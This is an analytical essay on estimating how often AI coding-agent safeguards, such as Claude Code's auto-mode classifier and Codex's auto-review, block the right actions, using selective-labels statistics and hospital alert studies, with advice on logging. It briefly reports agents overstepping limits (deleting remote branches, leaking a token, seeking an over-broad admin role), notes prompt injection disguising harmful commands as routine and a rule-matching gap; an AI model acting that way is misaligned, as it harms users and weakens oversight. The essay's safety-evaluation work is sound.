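# Estimating how often an AI agent's safeguard is right from the warnings users override

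## Warnings, overrides and the outcomes that go unseen

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, carries out a task by acting on a computer. The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of *tool calls*, structured requests that each name a tool (such as a command line or web browser) and supply its input. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent may make dozens of these calls to read files, edit one, run the tests and push the change to a repository that colleagues share.

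Some of an AI agent's tool calls do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature in the company's coding agent, lists incidents from its log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to a compute cluster. Developers therefore place *safeguards* between the agent and its tools. A safeguard is any rule, classifier or prompt that can stop an action before it runs.

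It is hard to tell whether a safeguard stops the right actions, because an action that never ran has no consequences to examine. Many safeguards let users overrule them, however, and when a user does, the action runs and people can examine its effects. Records of these overrides are easy to collect and come from real work, but they are a biased sample because users choose which warnings to overrule.

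### Prompts, warnings and hard blocks

Most of the stops that users of coding agents encounter involve no assessment of danger. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the software asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The prompt depends on the type of action, so running a project's tests can trigger it just as deleting a directory can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. This is not an override rate, because a user who approves a routine prompt has not overruled a warning.

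*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 720 needed permission to go beyond the agent's normal limits, and each would have interrupted a user if approval were manual. When a second model reviewed the 720 instead, it denied seven. A log of manual approvals from the same work could hold hundreds of entries, with only a handful for actions the second model denied.

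A *warning* is a safeguard's flag on a particular action, which the user can overrule. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, is meant to stop that deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. If the user did mean the remote branches, they can say so and let the deletion go ahead, which is an *override*. A *heeded* warning is any warning the user did not override. The user may have agreed with it, or may not have noticed it because the agent had already moved on.

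A *hard block* is a stop that the user cannot overrule from within the product's current mode. Claude Code has both hard blocks and stops that the user can overrule, and Anthropic lets users and administrators edit the lists. Its "soft deny" rules block destructive actions unless the user explicitly asks for them. Its "hard deny" rules, which by default cover sending private data to outside destinations, apply whatever the user asks for, although the user can still leave the mode or type the command by hand. A deny rule in the general permission settings applies in every mode. Users can also have Claude Code ask before every command that begins with `git push`. That prompt doesn't single out any particular push, so it counts as a routine prompt.

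### Overriding a block in Claude Code

In auto mode, the classifier takes over the user's job of approving actions. By late November 2026 Anthropic had made this mode the default starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules apply first. After that, most reads and most edits inside the project directory run without review, and the classifier handles nearly everything else. Its long default list of blocked actions includes force-pushing (overwriting a shared branch's history), running a script straight from the internet, and deploying to production. Some blocks are due more to missing information than to danger. For example, the classifier blocks a forced recursive delete if the target is a shell variable whose value does not appear in its input, but this block no longer applies once the agent writes out the literal path.

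The agent receives notice of the block, with a reason that is usually just the name of the matching rule, and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent then usually finds another way or asks the user for approval. Claude Code notifies the user, but many warnings in auto mode involve no human decision, and all of those count as heeded.

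A user can step in at several points. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting; approving the prompted action turns auto mode on again. Before then, the user can open the permissions menu and approve a recently blocked action so that the agent may retry it. The user can also write the approval in the chat, but it has to be specific. A message that names the branch can clear a blocked force-push, normally for that one push only, but "You can force-push" is too general. Finally, the user can leave auto mode and answer an ordinary prompt. An action approved that way runs like any other approved command, and its connection to the earlier block is easy to lose.

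Two kinds of denial fall outside this estimate. When the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code still denies the action, but that denial reflects a technical failure rather than a judgement that could be right or wrong. An unattended run, started from a script, has no way to prompt anyone, so it produces no overrides. The blocked action does not run, and the agent keeps working.

### Overriding a denial in Codex

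OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval. Normally, these requests go to a person, who can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Users can also turn on auto-review, which sends the same requests to a separate reviewer agent and leaves the sandbox unchanged.

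OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page from May 2026, describes what happens after a denial. The main agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within its last fifty reviews.

To override a denial, the user types `/approve` and picks one action from a list of up to ten recent denials. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. The reviewer then checks the retry, with the user's approval among its inputs, but it can still deny the action if the policy does not let users overrule that class of denial.

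In Codex, an action does not always run after the user overrides a warning, because the reviewer must then pass it too. The only outcomes anyone can examine come from actions that both the user and the reviewer allowed, and the reviewer is the safeguard whose accuracy is in question. Similarly, an approval typed in the Claude Code chat works only if the classifier accepts that it covers the action.

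OpenAI may have changed the exact limits since May. It still offered the mode in September. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, gives the mode a label that translates as "Approve for me". Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the release notes, lists engineering work on the reviewer as late as 18 November.

Of the seven denials in the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, four led the agent to a safer alternative and three made it stop and ask the user. At those ratios, it would take about 143,000 actions to produce 100 denials, and the agent would bring about 43 of them to the user. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the setup, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

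### Block precision

*Block precision*, the share of warned or blocked actions that would have caused harm if they had run, is one natural meaning of "how often the safeguard is right". Leaving hard blocks aside for now, we can sort every warning by whether the user overrode it and whether the action was harmful.

| | Harmful if run | Harmless if run |
|---|---|---|
| **Overridden** | A: observable after the run | B: observable after the run |
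| **Heeded** | C: not observable | D: not observable |

Block precision is then (A + C) / (A + B + C + D). A log can supply A and B if the overridden action ran and someone judged the result. It can also supply C + D, the number of heeded warnings, but not C and D separately. Where users heed most warnings, block precision depends largely on the split between C and D. Hard blocks add cases only to the lower row. Claude Code's default hard block covers leaks of private data, so overrides give no information about how often the safeguard is right in one of the categories its makers worry about most.

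The lower row is easy to fill in by intuition, but some of the entries are forecasts. Anthropic describes three internal incidents that it says auto mode prevented. In one, after an upload to an internal drive had failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress. In the third, a user asked for read-only billing access and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. The second case looks safe to enter in cell C. The third is less clear, because an over-broad role does harm only if someone later misuses it, deliberately or by mistake. Nobody granted the role, so nobody will find out whether that would have happened. Counting it as a harm prevented is a forecast, though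 it may be a good one.

Published error rates are not enough to calculate block precision either, because the share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Anthropic reported that an early version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. If one action in 100 were dangerous, those rates would give about 830 correct blocks and 396 mistaken ones per 100,000 actions, a block precision of 68%. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, the same classifier would make about 83 correct blocks and 400 mistaken ones, a block precision of 17%.

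### The selective labels problem and its hospital form

The two empty cells are an instance of a general difficulty that Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example was bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can fail to return to court, so nobody learns what the jailed ones would have done. Similarly, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In each case a person's decision determines which outcomes are recorded, and that person may have acted on information missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. The user of a coding agent is in the same position as the judge. A user who knows that a branch is a scratch copy will let the agent delete it, but the log may hold two identical delete commands and no record of why the user allowed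 one of them, so comparing the commands cannot show what made that one different.

The closest studied parallel is the medication alert. When a doctor enters a prescription in a hospital's ordering system, software checks it against the patient's allergies and other drugs and may display an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. After an override the patient usually gets the drug, and for two decades researchers have followed such patients to see who was harmed. If the doctor heeds the alert, the patient does not get the drug, so researchers can't observe whether it would have caused harm, just as they can't observe the effect of a command that never ran.

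The comparison with hospital alerts has limits. Prescribers are trained for the decisions they make, whereas the user of a coding agent may be approving a shell command they cannot read. Hospital staff record a patient's symptoms and test results for days after a drug is given, whether or not anyone suspects it of causing harm, but few users keep a similar record after a credential leaks. Pharmacologists have catalogued most of the harms that hospital alerts concern, so a reviewer knows what to look for, while the damage from an agent's action depends on what the agent touched. Prescribers also decide on alerts about orders they wrote themselves. In Claude Code and Codex, the agent proposes the action and is the first to receive the objection, so a user who does get to decide may be seeing the command for the first time.

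## What overridden warnings measure, and how far it lies from block precision

Suppose a team has an ideal record of its overridden warnings. Every overridden action ran, someone correctly judged whether it did harm, and the team knows how many warnings users heeded. Real labels contain mistakes, which *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats as a separate source of bias, but the difficulty described here would remain even if every label were correct.

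From this record the team can calculate the harm rate among overrides, which is the number of harmful overrides divided by all overrides, or A / (A + B) in the four cells introduced earlier. This rate is easy to mistake for block precision, but the two are equal only if users override warnings about harmful and harmless actions at the same rate.

### The part of precision that nobody sees

Let p be block precision and r the override rate. Let x be the share of overridden actions that did harm, and y the share of heeded actions that would have done harm. Users either override a warning or heed it, so

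p = r × x + (1 − r) × y

Precision is the override rate (r) times the harm rate among overridden warnings (x), plus the share of warnings heeded (1 − r) times the harm rate among heeded warnings (y). The record gives r and x, but nobody observes y.

Suppose a safeguard issues 1,000 warnings, 200 of them about actions that would do harm, so its precision is 20%. Its fairly discerning users override 30% of the warnings about harmful actions and 90% of the warnings about harmless ones, so 60 harmful and 720 harmless actions run. The override rate is 78%, and the harm rate among overrides is 60 out of 780, or 7.7%. The other 140 harmful actions are among the 220 heeded warnings, so y is about 64%. Putting these into the equation gives 6 percentage points of precision from the overrides and 14 from the heeded warnings, which have no outcomes to measure.

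Economists worked through the same equation early in the coronavirus pandemic, when health authorities had tested few people. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, split the infection rate into a part for tested people and a part for untested people. They showed that without credible information about untested people, the range of possible infection rates is at least as wide as the untested share of the population. About 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test by 6 April 2020, so the range there was more than 99 percentage points wide.

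In the running example, the heeded share is 22%. A team that knew nothing about y could say only that precision lies between 6%, if no heeded warning was right, and 28%, if all of them were. Both the true 20% and the misleading 7.7% fall inside that range. The range is much wider where few warnings reach a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If only one warning in ten reached a user, and those users behaved as before, the record would hold 78 overrides, about 6 of them harmful. The harm rate among overrides would still be 7.7%, but precision could be anything from 0.6% to 92.8%.

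### The selection ratio

The gap between x and p depends on how much more or less readily users override the harmful actions. Let u be the chance that users override a warning about a harmful action, and v the chance that they override one about a harmless action. Out of N warnings, p × N concern harmful actions, and users let u × p × N of those run. They also let v × (1 − p) × N harmless actions run. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of harm among overrides, meaning the number of harmful actions for each harmless one. N cancels, which leaves

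x / (1 − x) = (u / v) × p / (1 − p)

The fraction u / v is the *selection ratio*. The odds of harm among overrides are the true odds multiplied by this ratio. In the example, the true odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the selection ratio is 0.30 / 0.90, or one third. The odds among overrides are therefore 0.083, or 60 to 720, which again gives 7.7%.

Statisticians use this identity to correct for deliberate subsampling. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) concerns data in which one outcome is rare, where researchers save computation by keeping most of the rare cases and discarding many of the common ones. The log odds in the reduced sample then differ from the true log odds by a constant, the log of the ratio of the two acceptance rates. The researchers set those rates, so they can subtract the constant. With overridden warnings, users set the rates and nobody records them, so the constant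 is unknown.

The selection ratio is easy to confuse with a similar quantity in the literature. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) uses an odds ratio to measure how well targeted testing was. It divides the odds that an infected person gets a test by the odds that an uninfected person does. Applied to overrides, this odds ratio compares overridden warnings with heeded ones, whereas the selection ratio compares overridden warnings with all warnings. The two are close if users override few warnings. With u at 3% and v at 9%, for example, the selection ratio is 0.33 and the odds ratio is 0.31. In the running example, the selection ratio is still 0.33 but the odds ratio is 0.05. Putting 0.05 into the formula above would give a harm rate of 1.2% among overrides instead of 7.7%.

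In the table below, the safeguard and its 1,000 warnings stay the same and only the users change. Indiscriminate users override 90% of warnings, whether or not the action is harmful. Misled users override 95% of warnings about harmful actions and 60% of warnings about harmless ones.

| | Discerning users | Indiscriminate users | Misled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that ran (of 200) | 60 | 180 | 190 |
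| Harmless actions that ran (of 800) | 720 | 720 | 480 |
| Override rate | 78% | 90% | 67% |
| Selection ratio | 0.33 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Harm rate among overrides | 7.7% | 20% | 28.4% |
| Harm rate among heeded warnings | 63.6% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Block precision | 20% | 20% | 20% |

*A statistical model of COVID-19 testing in populations* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2021) expresses the same three possibilities with one parameter, which corresponds to the logarithm of the selection ratio. The parameter is positive when testers favour infected people, negative when they favour uninfected people, and zero when testing is unbiased.

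### Good judgement makes the safeguard look worse

The discerning users stop 140 of the 200 harmful actions and only 80 of the 800 harmless ones. Because they judge well, their overrides make the safeguard appear wrong more than nine times in ten, when it is wrong eight times in ten. If they never overrode a warning about a harmful action, the harm rate among overrides would be zero whatever the safeguard's precision.

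The 7.7% harm rate among overrides correctly measures how often users were wrong when they overruled the safeguard, but this is different from block precision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) makes a similar distinction about models trained on outcomes that human decisions have filtered. Such a model estimates how often something happens among the cases people let through, rather than among all cases. A team might want the harm rate among overrides because it describes the risk that overriding adds, but it reflects the users' decisions as much as the safeguard's.

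The distortion also makes comparisons between safeguards unreliable. Suppose a second safeguard has a precision of 40%, twice that of the first, and discerning users with a selection ratio of one third. Then 18% of its overrides are harmful. If the first safeguard has indiscriminate users, 20% of its overrides are harmful, so the worse safeguard looks slightly better. A team comparing two versions of one safeguard faces the same risk if the users changed between versions.

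This bias can appear even when users don't judge individual actions well. Suppose the 1,000 warnings come from two rules that issue 500 each, and 175 of the first rule's warnings are right but only 25 of the second's. Going only by each rule's reputation, users override 40% of the first rule's warnings and 80% of the second's. Within each rule the selection ratio is 1, and the overrides give the correct harm rates of 35% and 5%. Pooled, however, 90 of the 600 overridden actions are harmful, which is 15% rather than the true 20%, because the less precise rule supplies two thirds of the overrides but only half of the warnings.

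A team that has logged which rule fired can correct for this distortion by weighting each rule by its number of warnings. It cannot correct for facts that users knew but that are missing from the log, such as which of two branches was only a scratch copy. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) treats unrecorded facts that affect both the decision and the outcome as the central obstacle in selective-labels problems. Such facts can push the selection ratio below 1 even within a single rule.

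Users may also refuse some kinds of action every time. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that methods for correcting a biased sample usually assume that every case had some chance of entering it, and that selective labels often violate this assumption. Their example is a defendant whom the law makes ineligible for bail. If every user refuses to let an agent drop a production database, the record holds no outcomes for that kind of command, however many warnings the safeguard issues. The record also lacks outcomes for hard-blocked actions, because users cannot override a hard block.

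Collecting more overrides does not help with any of this. If the team in the example waited until it had 100,000 warnings, it would have 78,000 overrides and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7.5% to 7.9%, which looks precise but is far from the true value. A random sample of 11 warnings with known outcomes would have a slightly smaller mean squared error. Dempsey (2020), in *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, found something similar in real data. Estimates of infection based on the millions of molecular tests taken in the United States had the same mean squared error as a small simple random sample.

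### Careless approval gives good labels and lets the harm happen

Indiscriminate users override without regard to what the action would do, so the actions they override are an almost ideal sample of all warned actions, and the 20% harm rate among them equals the safeguard's precision. However, these users let 180 of the 200 harmful actions run, compared with 60 for the discerning users. If a team improved its warnings so that users read them properly, it would prevent 120 harms, but its apparent precision would fall from 20% to 7.7%.

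Many users of coding agents may be close to this type. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites earlier research on permission prompts which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. The extreme case is a user who turns approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and attributes 80 of them partly to users who had enabled a mode that allows every action without asking. For those users, u and v are both 100%. If a safeguard kept silently recording its flags in such a mode, every flagged action would run and have an outcome, but the safeguard would prevent none of the harm.

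Whether the estimate is "nearly unbiased" also depends on what happens after the user's decision. In Codex, the reviewer checks the action again after the user approves a retry, and it can refuse. Suppose the reviewer blocks 200 harmful and 800 harmless actions, and indiscriminate users override 90% of each. If the second check then stops half of the harmful retries and a tenth of the harmless ones, 90 harmful and 648 harmless actions run. The harm rate among actions that ran is 12.2%, compared with 20% among those blocked. The users' selection ratio is 1, but the second check multiplies it by 0.56. Because the second check stops harmful retries more often than harmless ones, the first denials look less accurate than they were.

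Careless users can also end up heeding warnings, because in auto mode a block stays in place if nobody notices it. If users overrode a random 2% of the 1,000 warnings, there would be about 20 overrides. The harm rate among them would on average match the rate among all 1,000 warnings, but it would typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

### Misled users reverse the bias

A selection ratio above 1 means that users override warnings about harmful actions more readily than warnings about harmless ones. This can happen simply because the harmful actions look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports partly to approval prompts that show a command but not its effect on the files. Its example is a prompt to run a Python setup script, which looks ordinary even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A forced recursive delete of a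 temporary build folder looks frightening but is harmless. A user who judges by appearance would approve the script and refuse the deletion. Nearly all the reports are about things that went wrong, so they illustrate how users come to approve harmful commands but cannot establish how often users refuse harmless ones.

An attacker can produce the same pattern deliberately. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that instructions hidden in content an agent reads can steer the agent. An attacker writing such instructions has a strong incentive to choose a harmful command that resembles ordinary work.

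In the example, misled users let 190 harmful actions run and stop 320 harmless ones. The harm rate among overrides is 28.4%, which overstates how often the safeguard is right, because only 10 of the 330 heeded warnings were right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes the equivalent problem for bail. If the defendants whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended, accuracy figures based only on released defendants overstate how well the system performs.

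The ratio can rise above 1 without anyone being deceived. In the pandemic, people with symptoms sought tests, so tested people were infected more often than the general population. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* compares the share of positive results in targeted testing with estimates from a randomised survey of the same local areas, and the targeted figures are clearly biased upward. Something similar could happen with agents if users override only when the task matters. For example, a user might override a blocked deployment to production because it has to be done that day, but not a blocked change to a test script, because the agent finds another way. If the important tasks are also the dangerous ones, the overridden actions will be harmful more often than the other blocked ones.

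The harm rate among overrides, x, is a floor on precision only if heeded warnings are right at least as often as overridden ones. One might expect this because users heed the warnings that seem most serious. Manski and Molinari made the mirror-image assumption about testing, that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, and defended it by pointing to the symptoms people needed to qualify for a test. With a precision of 20%, the floor holds for discerning users, whose overrides have a harm rate of 7.7%, but fails for misled users, whose overrides have a harm rate of 28.4%.

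Most logs will contain users of all three kinds, and their biases can cancel. If half of the warnings went to discerning users and half to misled ones, 125 harmful and 600 harmless actions would run, and the harm rate among overrides would be 17.2%. That is close to the true value only by coincidence, and it would change if the mix of users changed.

### Why a high override rate does not reveal precision

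It is natural to read a high override rate as a sign that most warnings are wrong. The override rate is

r = p × u + (1 − p) × v

so it depends on precision and on both of the users' habits. Indiscriminate users who override 90% of everything produce an override rate of 90% whether the safeguard's precision is 1% or 99%.

Anyone who knows u and v can solve this equation for p, provided the two differ. For the discerning users, p is (0.9 − r) / 0.6, and their override rate of 78% correctly gives a precision of 20%. All three groups received the same warnings, so the precision is 20% for the other two as well, but the same formula gives zero from the indiscriminate users' 90% and 38% from the misled users' 67%.

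Approval rates for ordinary permission prompts pose the same problem of interpretation. Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode reported that users approve 93% of prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. Anthropic reads the August figure as a sign that many users approve reflexively, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Either explanation would push the rate up, so we can't tell them apart from the rate alone. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do refuse things in some settings. This supports the reflexive reading but doesn't settle it, because plans and shell commands differ in how often there is something to object to.

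### Why a small heeded share can still matter

If users override 97% of warnings, only 3% of outcomes are missing, but how much that matters depends on how 3% compares with the precision. With 10,000 warnings and a precision of 20%, 2,000 warnings concern harmful actions. If all 300 heeded warnings were right, the harm rate among overrides is 1,700 out of 9,700, or 17.5%. If none were right, it is 20.6%. Both rates are close to the true precision of 20%.

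Now suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 warnings concern harmful actions, a precision of 1%. All 100 could be among the 300 warnings that users heeded. If 80 of them were, the 9,700 overridden warnings would include only 20 harmful actions, a rate of 0.2%. An estimate from the overrides alone would then make the safeguard look about five times less precise than it is.

Harm this rare is most likely to be found in routine permission prompts, where the size of the error depends on whether the few refusals are of dangerous commands. Paid testers in an Anthropic experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. At that rate, the 300 refusals would include about 14 of the 100 harmful actions, and the other 86 would run. The harm rate among approved actions would then be 0.9%, close to the true 1%.

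## Recording what was warned, overridden and run

An override permits an action, but the action may still not happen. A second check can stop it, the command can fail, or the user can change their mind. If a team logs only the user's decision, it will count these cases as actions that ran and did no harm, and its harm rate among overrides will be too low. Hospital researchers face the same problem, because a prescriber can override an alert about a drug that the patient never receives.

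### From 1,525 alerts to 11 adverse events

Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied high-dose alerts in six adult intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from September 2016 to April 2017. The software displayed an alert when a prescriber ordered a dose at least 5% above the daily maximum in a commercial drug database, or any high dose of certain high-risk drugs. Two reviewers judged whether each override was appropriate, using criteria that a group of clinicians had written in advance. If the patient then received the drug, the researchers searched the chart for the type of adverse drug event (harm from the drug) that the alert concerned, such as an abnormally slow heartbeat after a digoxin alert.

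| | Judged appropriate | Judged inappropriate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | | | 1,525 |
| Overridden | 1,259 | 159 | 1,418 |
| Patient received the drug | 791 | 20 | 811 |
| Adverse drug events | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Events per 100 drugs given | 1.3 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Events per 100 overrides | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Patients received the drug after only 20 of the 159 inappropriate overrides (12.6%), compared with about 63% of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves caught the errors afterward. Some were probably easy to spot, since 15 of the overrides involved apparent entry errors such as an extra zero at the end of a dose.

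The 811 drugs given are a biased sample of the 1,418 overridden orders because inappropriate orders were about a fifth as likely to be given as appropriate ones. Overridden orders are likewise a biased sample of all alerts. The 20 inappropriate orders that were given may have been the mildest of the 159 or just the hardest to notice, and the counts don't show which.

Overridden orders that never reach the patient also add to the missing outcomes. With an override rate of 93%, 107 of the 1,525 alerts were heeded, and another 607 orders stopped somewhere between the override and the patient. That leaves 714 alerts, or 47%, with no outcome. For block precision, overridden actions that never ran therefore belong with the heeded warnings. Without any assumption about those 714 alerts, the share of all alerts that would have led to an adverse event could be anywhere between 0.7% and 47.5%. If every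 overridden order had reached the patient and produced the same 11 events, the upper limit would have been under 8%.

### The headline comparison rests on one event

In their abstract, Wong and colleagues report 1.3 adverse events per 100 appropriately overridden alerts and 5.0 per 100 inappropriately overridden ones (p < 0.001). They conclude that inappropriate overrides were four times as likely to be associated with an event. The counts match these rates only when divided by the number of drugs given (10 of 791 is 1.3%, and 1 of 20 is 5.0%). Per 100 overrides, the unit stated in the abstract, the rates are 0.8 and 0.6, so the fourfold difference disappears.

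The right denominator depends on the question. A hospital should divide by drugs given to measure how dangerous these orders are once they reach a patient, and by overrides to measure how often an inappropriate override ends in harm when pharmacists and nurses check orders afterwards. The same choice arises with agents, and a harm rate means little unless its publisher says whether the denominator includes approved actions that never ran.

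Neither version of the comparison is strong evidence of a difference. The 5.0 comes from a single patient with acute kidney injury, whose dose of the antibiotic cefepime nobody had lowered to account for the injury. The patient became confused, and the reviewers rated this a possible effect of the drug. If they had judged it unrelated, the rate would have been zero. The 95% confidence interval for 1 event in 20 is about 0.1% to 25%.

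The paper's stated method is Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If 11 events fell at random among the 811 drugs given, at least one would land among the 20 inappropriate orders about 24% of the time, so p is about 0.24. This value is recalculated from the published counts and does not appear in the paper. With overrides as the denominator, p is 1. The source of the reported p < 0.001 is unclear from the published counts, although the difference in the share of orders that reached the patient (12.6% versus 63%) would easily meet that threshold.

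The recalculated value also has a weakness, because the test treats the 1,418 overrides as independent when they came from 755 patients, some of whom may have contributed several. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of inappropriate overrides makes the comparison difficult. They defend it as consistent with their earlier research, which found up to six times as many events after inappropriate overrides of other kinds of alert. That earlier result may well be sound, but the high-dose study adds almost no evidence for it.

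### What to keep for each warning

An agent works through software, so the software can record much of what hospital researchers had to extract from charts. Ordinary security logs are not enough because, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), they mostly cover what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and defenders have to work out why. Codex can therefore export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections it allowed or refused.

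Claude Code can export similar events. The table compares the fields needed to estimate block precision with what Anthropic documents for that export.

| Field to record | What Claude Code exports by default |
|---|---|
| The action and its arguments | The tool's name; arguments only if someone turns them on |
| The reason for the warning | No field; the matching rule's name appears in the conversation |
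| Whether a user saw it | Whether a user answered a prompt, but not whether they noticed a notification |
| The decision and stated reason | Accept or reject, and where the decision came from; no stated reason |
| Whether the action ran | A result event, marked as success or failure, when a call completes |
| Any later equivalent action | Shared session and prompt identifiers, but no link to the earlier call |
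| The outcome window | No field; local transcripts last 30 days unless someone changes the setting |

Arguments matter most, because without them a forced push and a directory listing can both appear as an accepted shell command. Leaving them out by default makes sense, since they can contain the same secrets as the session itself. Even with argument logging on, Claude Code cuts each input value off at 512 characters. A permission decision can also rewrite the input, so the action that runs may differ from the one that triggered the warning, and a team should keep both versions. It should also save the state of whatever the command is about to change, because it may be impossible to find out afterward what was there. Claude Code already runs `git status` before commands that would discard uncommitted work and passes the result to its classifier.

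The high-dose study shows why it is useful to record the reason for each warning. Of the 1,418 overrides, 429 concerned continuous infusions, and reviewers judged all but three of those appropriate. Many of the infusion orders followed the hospital's own guidelines, which the alert software did not take into account. The override rate alone would not have shown this, but the researchers knew which kind of order had set off each alert.

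For an agent, recording the name of the matching rule is useful but not enough, because a rule can change while its name stays the same. Releases of Claude Code add to the default block list, users can write their own rules in plain English, and recent versions let them choose the classifier model. The command `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules in force. Saving its output with each session, along with the classifier's model and version, lets a team avoid pooling warnings from different safeguards.

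Establishing whether a user saw a warning takes some care. The hospital also displayed its dose alerts to pharmacists and nurses, but the study counted only the prescribers' responses, so each alert had a defined reader. An agent's warning may have no reader, since the user may have answered the prompt, missed a notification or been away from the machine. Claude Code's export usefully distinguishes a user who chose "No" from one who dismissed the prompt without answering. In the terminal, the auto mode prompt for deleting a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, expires after two minutes, and Claude Code then denies the command. If the log records that denial as a rejection, a user who was away will be counted as having heeded the warning.

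Stated reasons are a limited guide to precision. Prescribers gave a reason for only 325 of the 1,418 overrides. They most often chose "Will monitor" (177 times) or "Benefit outweighs risk" (101 times), both of which are compatible with a correct alert. Only three overrides carried the reason "Inaccurate warning". A form for agent users should at least separate "this action is safe" from "I accept the risk" and offer an "I don't know" option. When a user approves an action in the chat, the log can keep the user's message.

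The record of whether an action ran needs more than a yes or no, because an action that failed may still have had an effect. A push that fails because a credential has expired changes nothing, but a deletion script that stops halfway with an error has already deleted something. Claude Code gives each call an identifier that appears on both the decision and the result, and passes it to hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in a session. One type of hook runs when the classifier denies a call and receives the exact input. By joining the decision, the result and the hook's data on this identifier, a team can follow a call from warning to result.

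The export does not link a blocked action to a later one with the same effect, as when a doctor heeds an alert but orders the same drug the next day. Comparing the text of commands will miss many such pairs. Anthropic warns that a rule matching commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder. The comparison has to look at effects, such as whether two commands would both overwrite the same branch. Someone must also decide how similar two effects must be to count as the same. An agent that deletes two named files after being blocked from deleting the whole folder has not done the blocked action.

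The last field, the outcome window, is the period over which someone looks for harm. In the high-dose study it ran from the override until the order stopped, so it excluded any harm that emerged later. Few agent actions have such a clear end. A colleague may notice a lost commit within a day, but a thief may not use a leaked access token for months. A team needs a different window for each type of action. For a leaked token, the window could last until someone revokes the token and checks for misuse. Each entry should include the date of the last check, since "no harm found after 14 days" is a weaker finding than "harmless". Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which will cut some windows short unless the team stores what it needs elsewhere.

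### Blocks that no user sees, and approvals that lead nowhere

Agents work around many blocks without involving the user. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a classifier denial. This figure does not measure how often a person looked at the denial and agreed with it.

If the log marks blocks that the agent resolved by itself as heeded, the override rate becomes hard to interpret. Suppose a safeguard blocks seven actions, the agent resolves four by itself and brings three to the user, and the user overrides one. The override rate is then 14% of all blocks but 33% of those the user decided. The 33% describes the user's judgement. The 14% shows how much of the safeguard's work shows up in overrides, and it is correct only if the four blocks without a user decision stay in the count of warnings. Those four are also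 a selected group, because the agent could find an alternative for each of them.

The products' own lists of denials cannot replace a log. Codex's list is short, and Claude Code's leaves out any denial where the classifier produced no verdict. That omission has little effect on an estimate of precision, but it will confuse anyone comparing the list with the number of actions that did not run. Codex's transcripts of its auto-review sessions are more complete. OpenAI says Codex saves them in a local folder by default, and a team can collect them before changing a policy.

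A user can also approve an action that still does not run, as when Codex's reviewer denies the approved retry. A log that stops at the user's approval would record the override but not its result, and a log of only the reviewer's verdicts would show two denials but not that the user disagreed with the first. The record needs to include the first denial, the approval and the second verdict as linked entries.

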